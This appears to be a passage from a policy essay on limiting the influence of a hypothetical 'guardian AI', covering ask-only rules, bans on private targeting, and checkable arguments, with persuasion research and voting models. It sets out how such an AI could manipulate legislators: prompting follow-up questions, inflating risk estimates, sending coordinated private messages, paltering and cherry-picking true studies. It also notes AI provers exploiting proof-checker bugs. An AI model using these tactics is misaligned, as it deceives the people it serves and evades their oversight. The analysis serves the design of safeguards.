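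In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban on in-person solicitation by accountants, partly because accountants, unlike lawyers, are not trained in persuasion. By that reasoning, the case for a ban is stronger when the persuader is more skilled.

But the ban on solicitation protects clients only until they consult a lawyer. After that, they depend on the lawyer's duty to act in their interests, and can sue if the lawyer neglects it. A legislator who consults a guardian AI has no such protection unless other rules provide it. The guardian serves humanity in general, and may think humanity would be better off if she changed her mind.

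### Getting people to ask

Legal ethics rules also generally forbid lawyers to pay other people to bring in clients. A guardian AI would need the same prohibition, since otherwise it could pay a journalist to raise a subject that it may not raise itself. But it would often not need to pay anyone. If a billion people use the guardian, somebody will ask about the laboratories every day, and if it may answer in public, a single question would allow it to address everyone. The rule would have to limit each answer to the person who asked. Even then, a sympathetic journalist could ask without being paid and print the reply.

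The guardian could also shape its answers to prompt further questions. If asked how many gene-synthesis laboratories there are, it might say that there are 400 and that it is concerned about three of them. Almost anyone would then ask which three. Each further question gives the guardian another turn in the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that AI conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In the field experiment, the news story and suggested questions helped to raise exposure from a third of users to 60 per cent in three weeks, even though users remained free to talk about whatever they liked.

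A rule could forbid the guardian from mentioning anything that the question did not require. This would prevent the remark about the three laboratories, but it would also prevent the guardian from telling people what they should have asked, as a doctor might tell a patient.

Leading questions are difficult for a different reason: the asker supplies the conclusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who wanted to keep a Republican from becoming mayor and asked Claude to help her vote strategically. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass. It's hard to see this as the AI imposing its views, because she set the goal herself. But suppose a campaigner asks the guardian for the best way to get every laboratory closed. The guardian would then be allowed to write his speeches, even though the people who hear them never asked it for anything. Limiting the guardian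 to questions about facts would prevent this, but would also make it a much less useful adviser.

Everyday reliance may be the hardest case, because it makes it difficult to tell what the person has asked to hear. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who was already using ChatGPT to plan meals and look for work when he spent hours going through his ballot with it. Someone who consults a guardian about everything gives it a chance every day to influence his views. If he asks whether to take a job at a biotechnology company, an honest answer might well include the chance that the government will shut the company down, along with the guardian's reasons for thinking it should.

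A loose version of the rule would let the AI say anything once someone has started a conversation, so it would have allowed all the covert arguments in the field experiment. A strict version would limit the AI to the subject the person raised, but in ordinary conversation the AI decides what counts as that subject.

### The guardian that cannot warn

Suppose the guardian learns through surveillance that a laboratory is about to mail a dangerous pathogen to a man who plans to release it. Nobody else suspects anything, so nobody has asked about the laboratory, and an ask-only rule without exceptions would require the guardian to say nothing.

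An AI guardian that can speak only when asked may still have the authority to act, since its job includes preventing engineered plagues. If it suspected that a laboratory order would be used to make one, it could send a robot to seize the parcel but could not telephone the laboratory and ask it to check the order. A rule meant to limit the AI's influence would therefore push it to use force instead of persuasion.

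Nearly everyone would therefore want an exception for emergencies, but the guardian would decide what counts as one. If the exception covered any danger with an expected toll above 1,000 deaths, a 1 per cent chance of a plague that kills ten million people would qualify, because its expected toll is 100,000. The guardian could sincerely believe every day that the gene-synthesis industry poses such a risk, and the exception would then permit the campaign that the rule was supposed to prevent.

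A narrower exception might cover only a named danger that is likely to strike within a week. This would allow a warning about the parcel but not a general campaign against laboratories. It would also prevent the guardian from warning about slower catastrophes, such as a gradual spread of dangerous techniques, until little time remained.

People could also ask a standing question. A legislature might instruct the guardian to report whenever it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that a particular laboratory will release a pathogen within a week. The guardian would then be answering a request, and people would have chosen the subject and the threshold in advance. But it would still supply the probability, so it could get a hearing by reporting an 8 per cent risk as 12 per cent.

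Normally, people could catch an AI that exaggerates dangers by comparing its estimates with what happened. But successful warnings prevent the events they predict, so after a decade an excellent guardian and an alarmist one might have the same record of a hundred warnings and no plagues. Erasing some warnings unread, as with the counterfactual oracle, would tell the two apart, but no government would agree to ignore real plague warnings to collect that data. Inspectors can do better when a warning names something they can examine, such as a parcel they can open.

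A human duty officer could receive each warning first and decide whether to pass it on. This would keep a false alarm from reaching the public directly, but the officer would hear the guardian's reasons for concern every working day and would be an obvious target for persuasion.

Letting the guardian volunteer warnings but not remedies would probably help more. It could report the parcel unasked, but it would have to wait for a question before arguing that all the laboratories should close. That question might come soon, because a legislature that has just learned it narrowly avoided a plague will want to know how to prevent the next one and will ask the guardian.

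## Would a ban on targeting individuals reduce its influence?

An ask-only rule still lets the guardian AI talk to a legislator alone. Nobody else would hear what it told her about the gene-synthesis laboratories, and it could tell her colleague something different. A ban on targeting individuals would be meant to prevent this, but "targeting" can mean several things.

The guardian might tailor its message with personal data, telling a farmer that an escaped pathogen could kill his cattle and a mother that it could close her children's school. It might reply to what people say, so that someone who worries about lost jobs gets an answer about jobs. Or it might choose whom to approach, focusing on the few legislators whose votes will decide the matter.

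Experiments suggest that personal data adds little to an AI's persuasiveness, although much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns it. Replying to what a person says seems to add more. Choosing whom to approach may matter most, because it can change the result of a vote even when every voter reasons correctly about what she hears.

### Does personal data make an AI more persuasive?

Some early results suggested that a ban would reduce an AI's influence. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* describes studies in which ChatGPT wrote messages matched to people's personality or political views, and these messages influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

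*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal data made an opponent more persuasive in live debates. Each of 900 participants argued a randomly chosen side of a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the ten-minute debate.

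GPT-4 with personal data had 81 per cent higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human without data. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time. Without data, GPT-4 was not significantly better than a human, and humans who received the data did no better than humans who didn't.

The relevant comparison for a ban on personal data is GPT-4 with the data against GPT-4 without it. The article originally reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the data raised the odds by 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 128. On the simpler measure, GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60 per cent of the time, but anything from 49 to 69 per cent would fit the results.

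A far larger set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a small benefit from targeting individuals. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In each persuasive conversation, the model argued for a set position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. The researchers measured the change in people's views on a 0–100 scale, relative to a control group.

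The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They gave the model each person's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained models on past conversations labelled with this information and nine other facts, such as age and party. They also trained a second model to pick whichever draft reply looked most persuasive for that particular person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Other changes made more difference:

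| Change | Estimated points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |

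Since the correction, these results conflict less than they seemed to, because the debate experiment is also consistent with a very small benefit from personal data. If personal data did help more in the debates, the length of the messages might explain why. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully, and knowing its opponent's age and politics could help it choose. In the larger experiments, GPT-4o could make more than 25 factual claims in a conversation, so it could try many arguments and had less need to know in advance which would work.

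*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also reports mixed results. Personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Tailoring is therefore risky for a persuader with poor data, but a guardian with worldwide surveillance would rarely have poor data.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of more intimate data. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size from the headset, along with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of those conversations and 26 per cent of the others. The sample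 is tiny, and the chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the data, so a more assertive style may explain the result. The chatbot was also limited to two sentences at a time, which fits the idea that personal data helps most when a persuader has to be brief, though two studies are weak evidence for it.

Nobody knows whether more skilled persuaders benefit more from personal data. GPT-4 may have been able to use the data in the debate experiment when humans couldn't, so a much better persuader might gain more from it. But there is hardly enough evidence to show a trend. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. A ban on personal data would remove about 5 per cent of an AI's influence today, based on the figures in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Even if a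 ban removed much more of a superhuman AI's influence, the remaining influence would still grow with the AI's skill.

### People supply the data when they answer

A ban on stored data would do little if the guardian could still hold conversations. If a legislator mentions that she is worried about jobs in her district, the guardian can then talk about jobs. This may be another reason personal data added so little in the larger experiments. Conversations averaged seven turns, so even a model without a file on someone could learn a good deal about them.

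In the same experiments, GPT-4.5's persuasive effect was 6.9 points with a written message and 3.6 points higher in a conversation. The whole gain can't be attributed to replying, because a conversation also has room for more facts, but the gain is about eight times what personal data added.

If the guardian resembled GPT-4.5, restricting it to written messages might therefore remove a third of its influence. This would help, but it would not set an upper limit on that influence, because a more skilled AI would also write better messages.

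### Choosing whom to approach

Even an AI that reads from a fixed script can gain influence by choosing who hears it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates that the most persuasive set-up would move people 15.9 points on average, but 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Part of the difference arises because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 has only 10 points left to move. Still, a guardian trying to win a vote needs to convert opponents. In the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who began opposed to a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

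Suppose 45 members of a 100-member legislature favour closing the laboratories and 55 oppose it. The guardian needs six converts. If it persuaded 48 per cent of the opponents it spoke to, it would need to speak to about 13 of them on average. If it had to pick members at random, nearly half of its conversations would be with people who already agreed, and it would need about 23 conversations. Legislators are probably harder to persuade than survey participants, but the guardian could work out which opponents were wavering and start with them.

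### Winning a vote with private messages

Private contact also lets a persuader tell different people different things. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) shows how much this can help, with the example of a government that wants to ban cars on certain days. The example applies equally well to the laboratories.

A committee of three will close the laboratories if at least two members vote for closure. Each member initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that closure is necessary, and votes for it if she thinks the chance is at least 50 per cent. The guardian wants closure whether or not it is necessary. The members know how it decides what to tell them, and each votes on her own belief.

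If the guardian must send everyone the same message, the three members always hold the same belief and vote together. They behave like the single judge facing the prosecutor, so the guardian does best with the prosecutor's strategy, recommending closure whenever it is necessary and in 3/7 of the cases where it isn't:

probability of closure = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.60

Now suppose it may send private messages.

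1. If closure is necessary, the guardian recommends it to all three members.
2. If closure is unnecessary, then in 9/14 of cases the guardian picks two members at random and recommends closure to them, but advises the third against it.
3. In the other 5/14 of those cases, it advises all three against closure.

When closure is unnecessary, any one member receives a recommendation to close with probability 9/14 × 2/3 = 3/7, exactly as before. Her belief after receiving it is:

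0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

This is just enough for her to vote for closure, and two such votes make a majority:

probability of closure = 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75

Counting votes explains the extra 15 percentage points. Closure is necessary in 30 of every 100 cases. A member follows a recommendation to close only if it is right at least half the time, so the guardian can mislead her in at most 30 of the other 70 cases. Across three members, that allows at most 90 mistaken votes. A public message misleads all three members at once, which produces 30 unnecessary closures. With private messages, the guardian can mislead just the two members needed for a majority, which produces 45. No scheme can produce more, because a majority requires at least two votes.

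The same counting works for larger bodies. With *n* members, *k* votes needed to win, a prior of *p* and a threshold of *t*, the probability of winning with private messages is at most:

*p* + (*n* / *k*) × *p*(1 − *t*) / *t*

If this comes to more than 1, the persuader can always win. In a legislature of 101 members where 51 votes are enough, the persuader's maximum chance of winning is about 0.89 with private messages, compared with 0.60 with a public message. Neither figure depends on the persuader's skill, so banning private messages would lower the maximum even for a highly skilled persuader, at least if hearers reason correctly.

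The guardian picks the members to mislead at random, so it needs no personal data, but it does need to coordinate its messages. If it sent each member an independent message with the same error rate, its chance of success would be about 58 per cent, slightly lower than in public. *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) likewise finds that a biased sender does no better in private than in public, and may do worse.

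Other models suggest that the advantage of coordinated private messages can be even larger. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) describes an election with seven voters that a persuader always wins with private messages but can never win with public ones. Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) show in *Pivotal persuasion* that a persuader can also exploit differences between voters. If some voters have more to lose than others by voting for a proposal, the persuader gains by talking to them separately, and those with less to lose are more likely to support the proposal when it is wrong.

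A careful committee member could defeat the three-voter scheme by asking when her vote would matter. When closure is necessary, all three members vote for it, so her vote doesn't change the result. Her vote is decisive only when the guardian has misled her and one colleague, so she should vote against closure whenever the guardian recommends it to her. Few real legislators are likely to reason this way, and in some models of large elections a persuader can get the outcome it wants even when voters do.

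The members could also compare messages. In every unnecessary closure, one of the three has learned that closure is unnecessary and could prevent it by telling the others. But talking to a few colleagues may not be enough. In *Persuading Communicating Voters*, Kerman and Tenev (2022) found that letting voters see the messages of their immediate neighbours in a network often did not reduce the persuader's gain.

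### One message for everyone

Under the strict version of the ban, the public-only rule, the guardian could speak only to everyone at once, in a place where anyone could answer. In the three-member committee, this would lower the chance of closure from 0.75 back to 0.60. It would also help the opposing advocate, who can't answer an argument that the guardian made in private.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that speaking in public can make a speaker more honest. Suppose the guardian wants laboratory owners to believe that a public register won't lead to closure, and campaigners to believe that it will. In private, it would tell each group whatever suited its purpose, so neither could learn anything from it. In public, a false answer that won over one group would lose the guardian support in the other. If it would lose more than it gained,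 it has reason to tell both groups the truth.

Farrell and Gibbons also found that a second audience can make a speaker less honest. The guardian might tell a health ministry frankly that a new vaccine works only moderately well, because both want to plan properly. If the public were also listening, the guardian might exaggerate the vaccine's effectiveness to get more people vaccinated, and the ministry could no longer rely on what it said.

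Requiring a single public message does not always limit the persuader either. In *Persuading Voters*, Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) imagine a candidate whose policy will please exactly one of three voters and disappoint the other two. All three mildly dislike the rival. If the voters know only this, each has a one-in-three chance of liking the policy, and all three choose the rival. If they know exactly what the policy is, two of them still choose the rival. But the candidate can truthfully name one voter whom the policy will disappoint. Each of the others then has an even chance of liking it, which is enough to win their votes, so the candidate always wins by two votes to one.

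A guardian could do something similar if closing laboratories would benefit some regions at the expense of others. The public-only rule therefore protects a group best when its members want the same thing. Castiglioni and his co-authors also prove that the best public strategy is, in general, too hard to compute even approximately, whereas the best private one is easy to compute. This difficulty offers little protection, because particular cases can still be easy, as the one with these three voters is.

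The guardian might also target people in public. It could publish 10,000 messages, each relevant to one person, and leave each person to find theirs. Anyone could answer the messages in principle, but nobody would have time to answer them all. The rule would therefore have to limit how many messages the guardian could send as well as how private they could be.

### Existing bans on private contact

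Courts already restrict private contact with the people who decide cases. In the United States, a lawyer generally may not discuss the merits of a pending case with the judge unless the other side can take part. The two may talk privately about matters such as scheduling, but the judge must then promptly tell the other side what the lawyer said and let it respond.

Federal law has a similar rule for formal agency hearings. Interested outsiders may not privately contact the deciding officials about the merits of a case. An official who receives such a message must put it on the public record, and a party that knowingly sent one may lose its case. Nobody has to prove that the message was misleading. A law on guardian AIs could copy this by requiring legislators to publish any private approach from the AI, so that enforcement didn't depend on the AI alone.

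However, these bans don't cover most ordinary rule-making or stop lobbyists from meeting legislators alone. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, lets people meet officials privately in many of its proceedings if they file a summary for the public record, normally within two business days. A guardian could publish a full transcript of a private meeting immediately. Its opponents could then answer, but the legislator would already have heard one side and might already have voted.

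European law restricts targeting more directly. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertising must have collected the data from the person concerned, with that person's explicit consent to this use. The regulation also forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or political opinions. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, advertisers must tell recipients the main parameters and logic used to select them, but the regulation does not govern chatbots.

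These limits cover both choosing an audience and tailoring a message, but only when the advertiser uses personal data. They would not cover the random choice of two committee members, even if the guardian were buying advertisements.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to chatbots. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A guardian that privately gave a legislator true but carefully chosen facts would probably not break this rule. Even if she could show that the conversation had changed her vote, she would struggle to identify a significant harm.

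### What people would lose

A public-only rule would end personal advice and tutoring from the guardian. A tutor has to see a pupil's mistake to correct it. A patient asking whether a drug is safe for her has to say what else she takes, which she may not want to do in public.

Banning only stored personal data would take less away from people, and they might not miss it much. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But a chatbot can seem useful without giving good advice, and even the version without stored data could reply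 privately to what people told it, which a public-only rule would prevent.

The loss would be smaller if other AIs did the teaching and advising. An AI tutor with no mandate to prevent catastrophes would have no particular reason to argue for closing laboratories. Goertzel's AI nanny does both jobs, since its workforce includes teacher robots. The tutor would have to be truly separate from the guardian, because a tutor built from the same model might share the guardian's opinions and pass them on to pupils one at a time.

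Some warnings would also have to stay private. If the guardian discovered that a laboratory's freezer had a faulty lock, announcing this publicly would alert thieves. An exception could let the guardian contact the laboratory only about the lock, then publish the exchange once the lock was fixed. If the guardian thought the faulty lock was a reason to close the laboratory, it would have to make that argument in public.

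## Can the AI be held to arguments that people can check?

If the guardian AI argued in public for closing the gene-synthesis laboratories, everyone could hear its argument, but a mistake in it might go unnoticed. A further safeguard would let the AI use only arguments that its listeners can check. They would then not have to rely on its honesty or on how convincing it sounds.

"Checkable" can mean several things, and each leaves people taking something on trust:

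| Kind of argument | How people check it | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program verifies every step | That the theorem means what they think it means |
| Interactive proof | They ask random questions that a false claim would probably fail | That the AI couldn't predict the questions |
| Sourced factual claim | They look up the source | That the AI hasn't left out other sources |
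| Reasoning a layperson can follow | They read it and look for mistakes | Their own ability to spot mistakes |

Machine-checked and interactive proofs can protect people however skilled the AI becomes, but they apply mainly to mathematics, software and a few physical tests. A guardian would mostly argue about risks and policies, where people would have to rely on sources and their own judgement.

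### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up". These equations describe how fluids move, and in a blowup the speed they give becomes infinite, which is impossible in nature. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this.

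People can know whether the proof is right without settling that dispute. OpenAI had it certified in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, which according to Scientific American "all but guarantees its correctness". Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, no matter who wrote the proof. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI first described its result on a press call without publishing the proof, so outsiders had to take its word for it, whereas anyone could machine-check the proofs that Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted.

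Mathematicians were using proof checkers to verify their arguments long before AI could write the proofs. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions Tom Hales, who wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was correct. Such projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. A guardian AI could fill them in itself, so requiring machine-checked proofs wherever possible would be little extra work for it.

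### What a proof checker leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about.

OpenAI's theorem concerns a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls this the crux, and notes that OpenAI did not intend to claim the problem's million-dollar prize. Someone who heard only that "the fluid equations blow up" might think the theorem covered a fluid with no outside force, which would need a separate proof.

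Small differences in wording can matter just as much. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean versions of a standard theorem, which is roughly that an unbroken curve over a closed stretch has a highest point. One version is faithful. Another is false because it doesn't exclude an empty stretch, which has no points at all. The third is trivially true because it only requires every point on the curve to have some point at least as high, which can be the point itself. Current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three.

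These mistakes are common even in problem sets that researchers use to test AI. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five of these sets and their later versions. Automated checks raised 4,833 possible faults, and a machine could confirm 398 of them, such as a theorem with a counterexample or one whose assumptions contradict each other. The paper also describes a bug in older versions of Lean that made some proofs appear to pass when the kernel had not properly checked them. At least three proofs claimed by the AI DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect AI provers trained by trial and error to exploit any loophole that earns them a reward, which would be an example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

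Translation can also hide a mistake by correcting it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' written proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small error that Lean would not accept, and the system silently corrected it so that the step would pass. If a guardian's spoken argument contained an error and its Lean version did not, people would believe the spoken argument because the Lean version had passed.

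Lean also can't check whether a theorem's assumptions about laboratories are true. Suppose the guardian proves that if 400 laboratories each miss two dangerous orders a year, and one missed order in 10,000 leads to a release, then people should expect a release about every 12 or 13 years. Lean can check the arithmetic, but it would still accept the theorem if each laboratory really missed two orders a century. The proof still helps, because people can skip it and concentrate on its assumptions, though they need some other way to check those.

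### Testing a claim with random questions

A person can sometimes test a claim she could not have worked out herself. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions that the prover can reliably answer only if the claim is true.

Suppose the guardian says that two vials have different contents, although no instrument that people have built can tell them apart. An inspector could test this as follows:

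1. She tosses a coin where the guardian can't see it. If it lands heads she takes a sample from vial A, and if tails from vial B.
2. She puts the sample in a new container, so that a scratch on the glass can't give it away, and asks the guardian which vial it came from.
3. She repeats this 20 times and rejects the claim at the first wrong answer.

If the contents differ, as the guardian says, it can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, it cannot infer the coin flip from the sample and can only guess. The probability of 20 correct guesses is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

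The inspector never finds out how the guardian tells the vials apart, and she doesn't need to. The one-in-a-million limit holds however eloquent or intelligent the guardian is, because neither quality reveals a hidden coin toss. But the inspector has learned only that the vials differ, and would need another test to find out whether one of them is dangerous.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend this idea to human verifiers, who make mistakes. They prove that a person can keep the probability of ever accepting a false claim below a level she has chosen, whatever strategy the AI uses. She must know how often a false claim could pass each check and how often she gets a check wrong. But every additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the inspector writes down the wrong vial once in 50 times, a true claim passes all 20 rounds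 only 67 per cent of the time. Using ten rounds raises that to 82 per cent, but a false claim then passes about once in 1,000 attempts.

Many claims can't be tested this way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks an AI's schedule by picking one of its requirements at random. If there are 50 requirements and a single clash, each pick has a one-in-50 chance of finding it. She would need 149 random picks for a 95 per cent chance of finding the clash, so she would do better to check all 50 requirements. Random questions work well when a false claim produces errors in many places or when a liar has to guess, but they work badly when the AI can hide a single mistake in a long argument, as a dishonest debater can in AI debate.

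### Hearers rarely notice false claims

The realistic standard for most of what a guardian would say about laboratories is a factual claim with a source. The rule could leave listeners to check these claims, but the evidence suggests they would do it badly.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relation). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. This is not very surprising, since the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and people had no time to look them up.

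People can even prefer the misleading argument. When Costello and colleagues had an AI without safeguards argue about conspiracy theories, participants rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted a theory and 3.84 when it argued against one. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have liked hearing that their suspicions were right.

An independent checker could do much better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an AI with web search rated the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Corrections also work if people hear them. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had a second AI go through the false claims. Belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the conversations. A sensible rule would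 therefore require someone to check the guardian's claims before the public hears them.

### Would a ban on false claims make the AI less persuasive?

Methods that make an AI more persuasive often make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive. However, 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

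The same experiments suggest that the models' advantage did not come from false claims, and that banning such claims would not remove it. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones added anything. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation runs out of those it can recall reliably and starts making false claims. If so, a guardian with a large supply of true facts could obey the ban and persuade people as well as before.

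In the conspiracy experiments, the AI lost much of its power to promote conspiracy theories when it had to use only accurate arguments. But in the conversations where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its usual effect, although fact-checking rated only about 6 per cent of its claims as clearly false.

The two sets of experiments probably had different results because they covered different topics. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so an honest advocate could find little evidence for them, while plenty of facts support each side of a disputed policy. An accuracy rule therefore reduces persuasiveness by an amount that depends on the subject, and the reduction may be smallest on the contested questions that a legislature has to decide.

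Costello and colleagues call the remaining influence paltering, or using true statements to mislead. Their AI could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true statements side by side to imply something false. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find no errors.

### Training an AI to write answers people can check

Another approach is to train the AI to give reasoning that people can follow and check for mistakes, a property researchers call legibility. Legibility can disappear when training rewards only right answers and not clear explanations.

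Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds to judge each one grew less and less accurate. The researchers then tried a game between two AIs. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger prover earned rewards for solutions the verifier accepted, sometimes in a helpful role that required correct solutions and sometimes in a sneaky role that required wrong ones. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the prover's latest attempts to fool it.

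Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate. People also got faster and better at judging those solutions, although the training used only an AI verifier. This is encouraging for people who hope to check a system more capable than they are.

However, the prover trained for legibility got about 60 per cent of problems right, while the one trained only for correctness got about 80 per cent. The game also produced a sneaky prover whose mistakes became subtler, such as a slip in turning words into an equation. A pilot study with some design flaws suggested that people got worse at finding these mistakes.

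In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. In their tests the pair got 56.9 per cent of problems right, almost exactly the same as the solver alone, while their version of the original method got 22.3 per cent. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

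The size of the gap between prover and verifier is more worrying for a guardian AI. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, illegible solutions. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have chosen poor settings, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak. Upgrading the guardian would widen the gap between it and the people checking its arguments, so arguments they can follow today might become illegible to them later.

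These methods also need an answer key, so that training can reward correct solutions and penalise wrong ones. No answer key exists for the question of whether the laboratories should close.

### Ten true studies out of a hundred

Even if every claim is true and every source sound, the AI still chooses which to present. Suppose the guardian has 100 good studies of gene-synthesis laboratories, 50 that favour closure and 50 that count against it. Each favourable study doubles the odds that closure is necessary, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each unfavourable one halves them. A legislator starts at even odds. If she reads everything, the studies cancel out:

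1 × 2⁵⁰ × (1/2)⁵⁰ = 1

But the guardian shows her ten studies, all in favour of closure. If she treats them as she would any other ten studies, her odds become:

1 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024

She is now 99.9 per cent sure that the laboratories must close, though the full evidence is evenly balanced. She could look up all ten studies and find that the guardian had described each one accurately. Her mistake is to overlook how it picked them. If she knew that it wanted closure and had many studies to choose from, she would realise that it could have found ten favourable ones whatever the rest showed, and they would hardly change her mind.

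An AI can be required to source every substantive claim and still win debates on either side. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which had to trace each such claim to one of more than three million pieces of evidence from school and college debates. Expert coaches thought it summarised its evidence more faithfully than human debaters did. It won eight of ten simulated debates when it argued for a proposal and nine of ten when it argued against one, though an AI judged these debates and there were only 20 of them.

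AI checkers don't solve the problem either. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI readers often accepted conclusions that a set of true fragments suggested but did not establish, even after a majority vote or a review by another AI. The readers did better when a separate monitor told them whether any fragment directly supported the conclusion. Such a monitor would flag an unsupported conclusion, but it wouldn't flag ten studies that each support closure. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a procedure can lead to the correct verdict and still leave an AI free to choose which truths it shows along the way.

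An opposing advocate could present ten studies from the other side, if it knew about them. The legislator could also stop the guardian from choosing which studies she sees by asking for a list of all 100 and drawing ten at random. The probability that all ten would favour closure is about 1 in 1,700. A draw of seven against three would still leave her with odds of 16 to 1, so chance could mislead her, but the guardian could not choose the direction.

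This works only if the list is complete. A guardian that compiled the list could leave studies off it, so an independent body would have to compile it, preferably by registering studies before anyone knows their results. The guardian might still influence which studies people carry out.

### Why arguments about values resist checking

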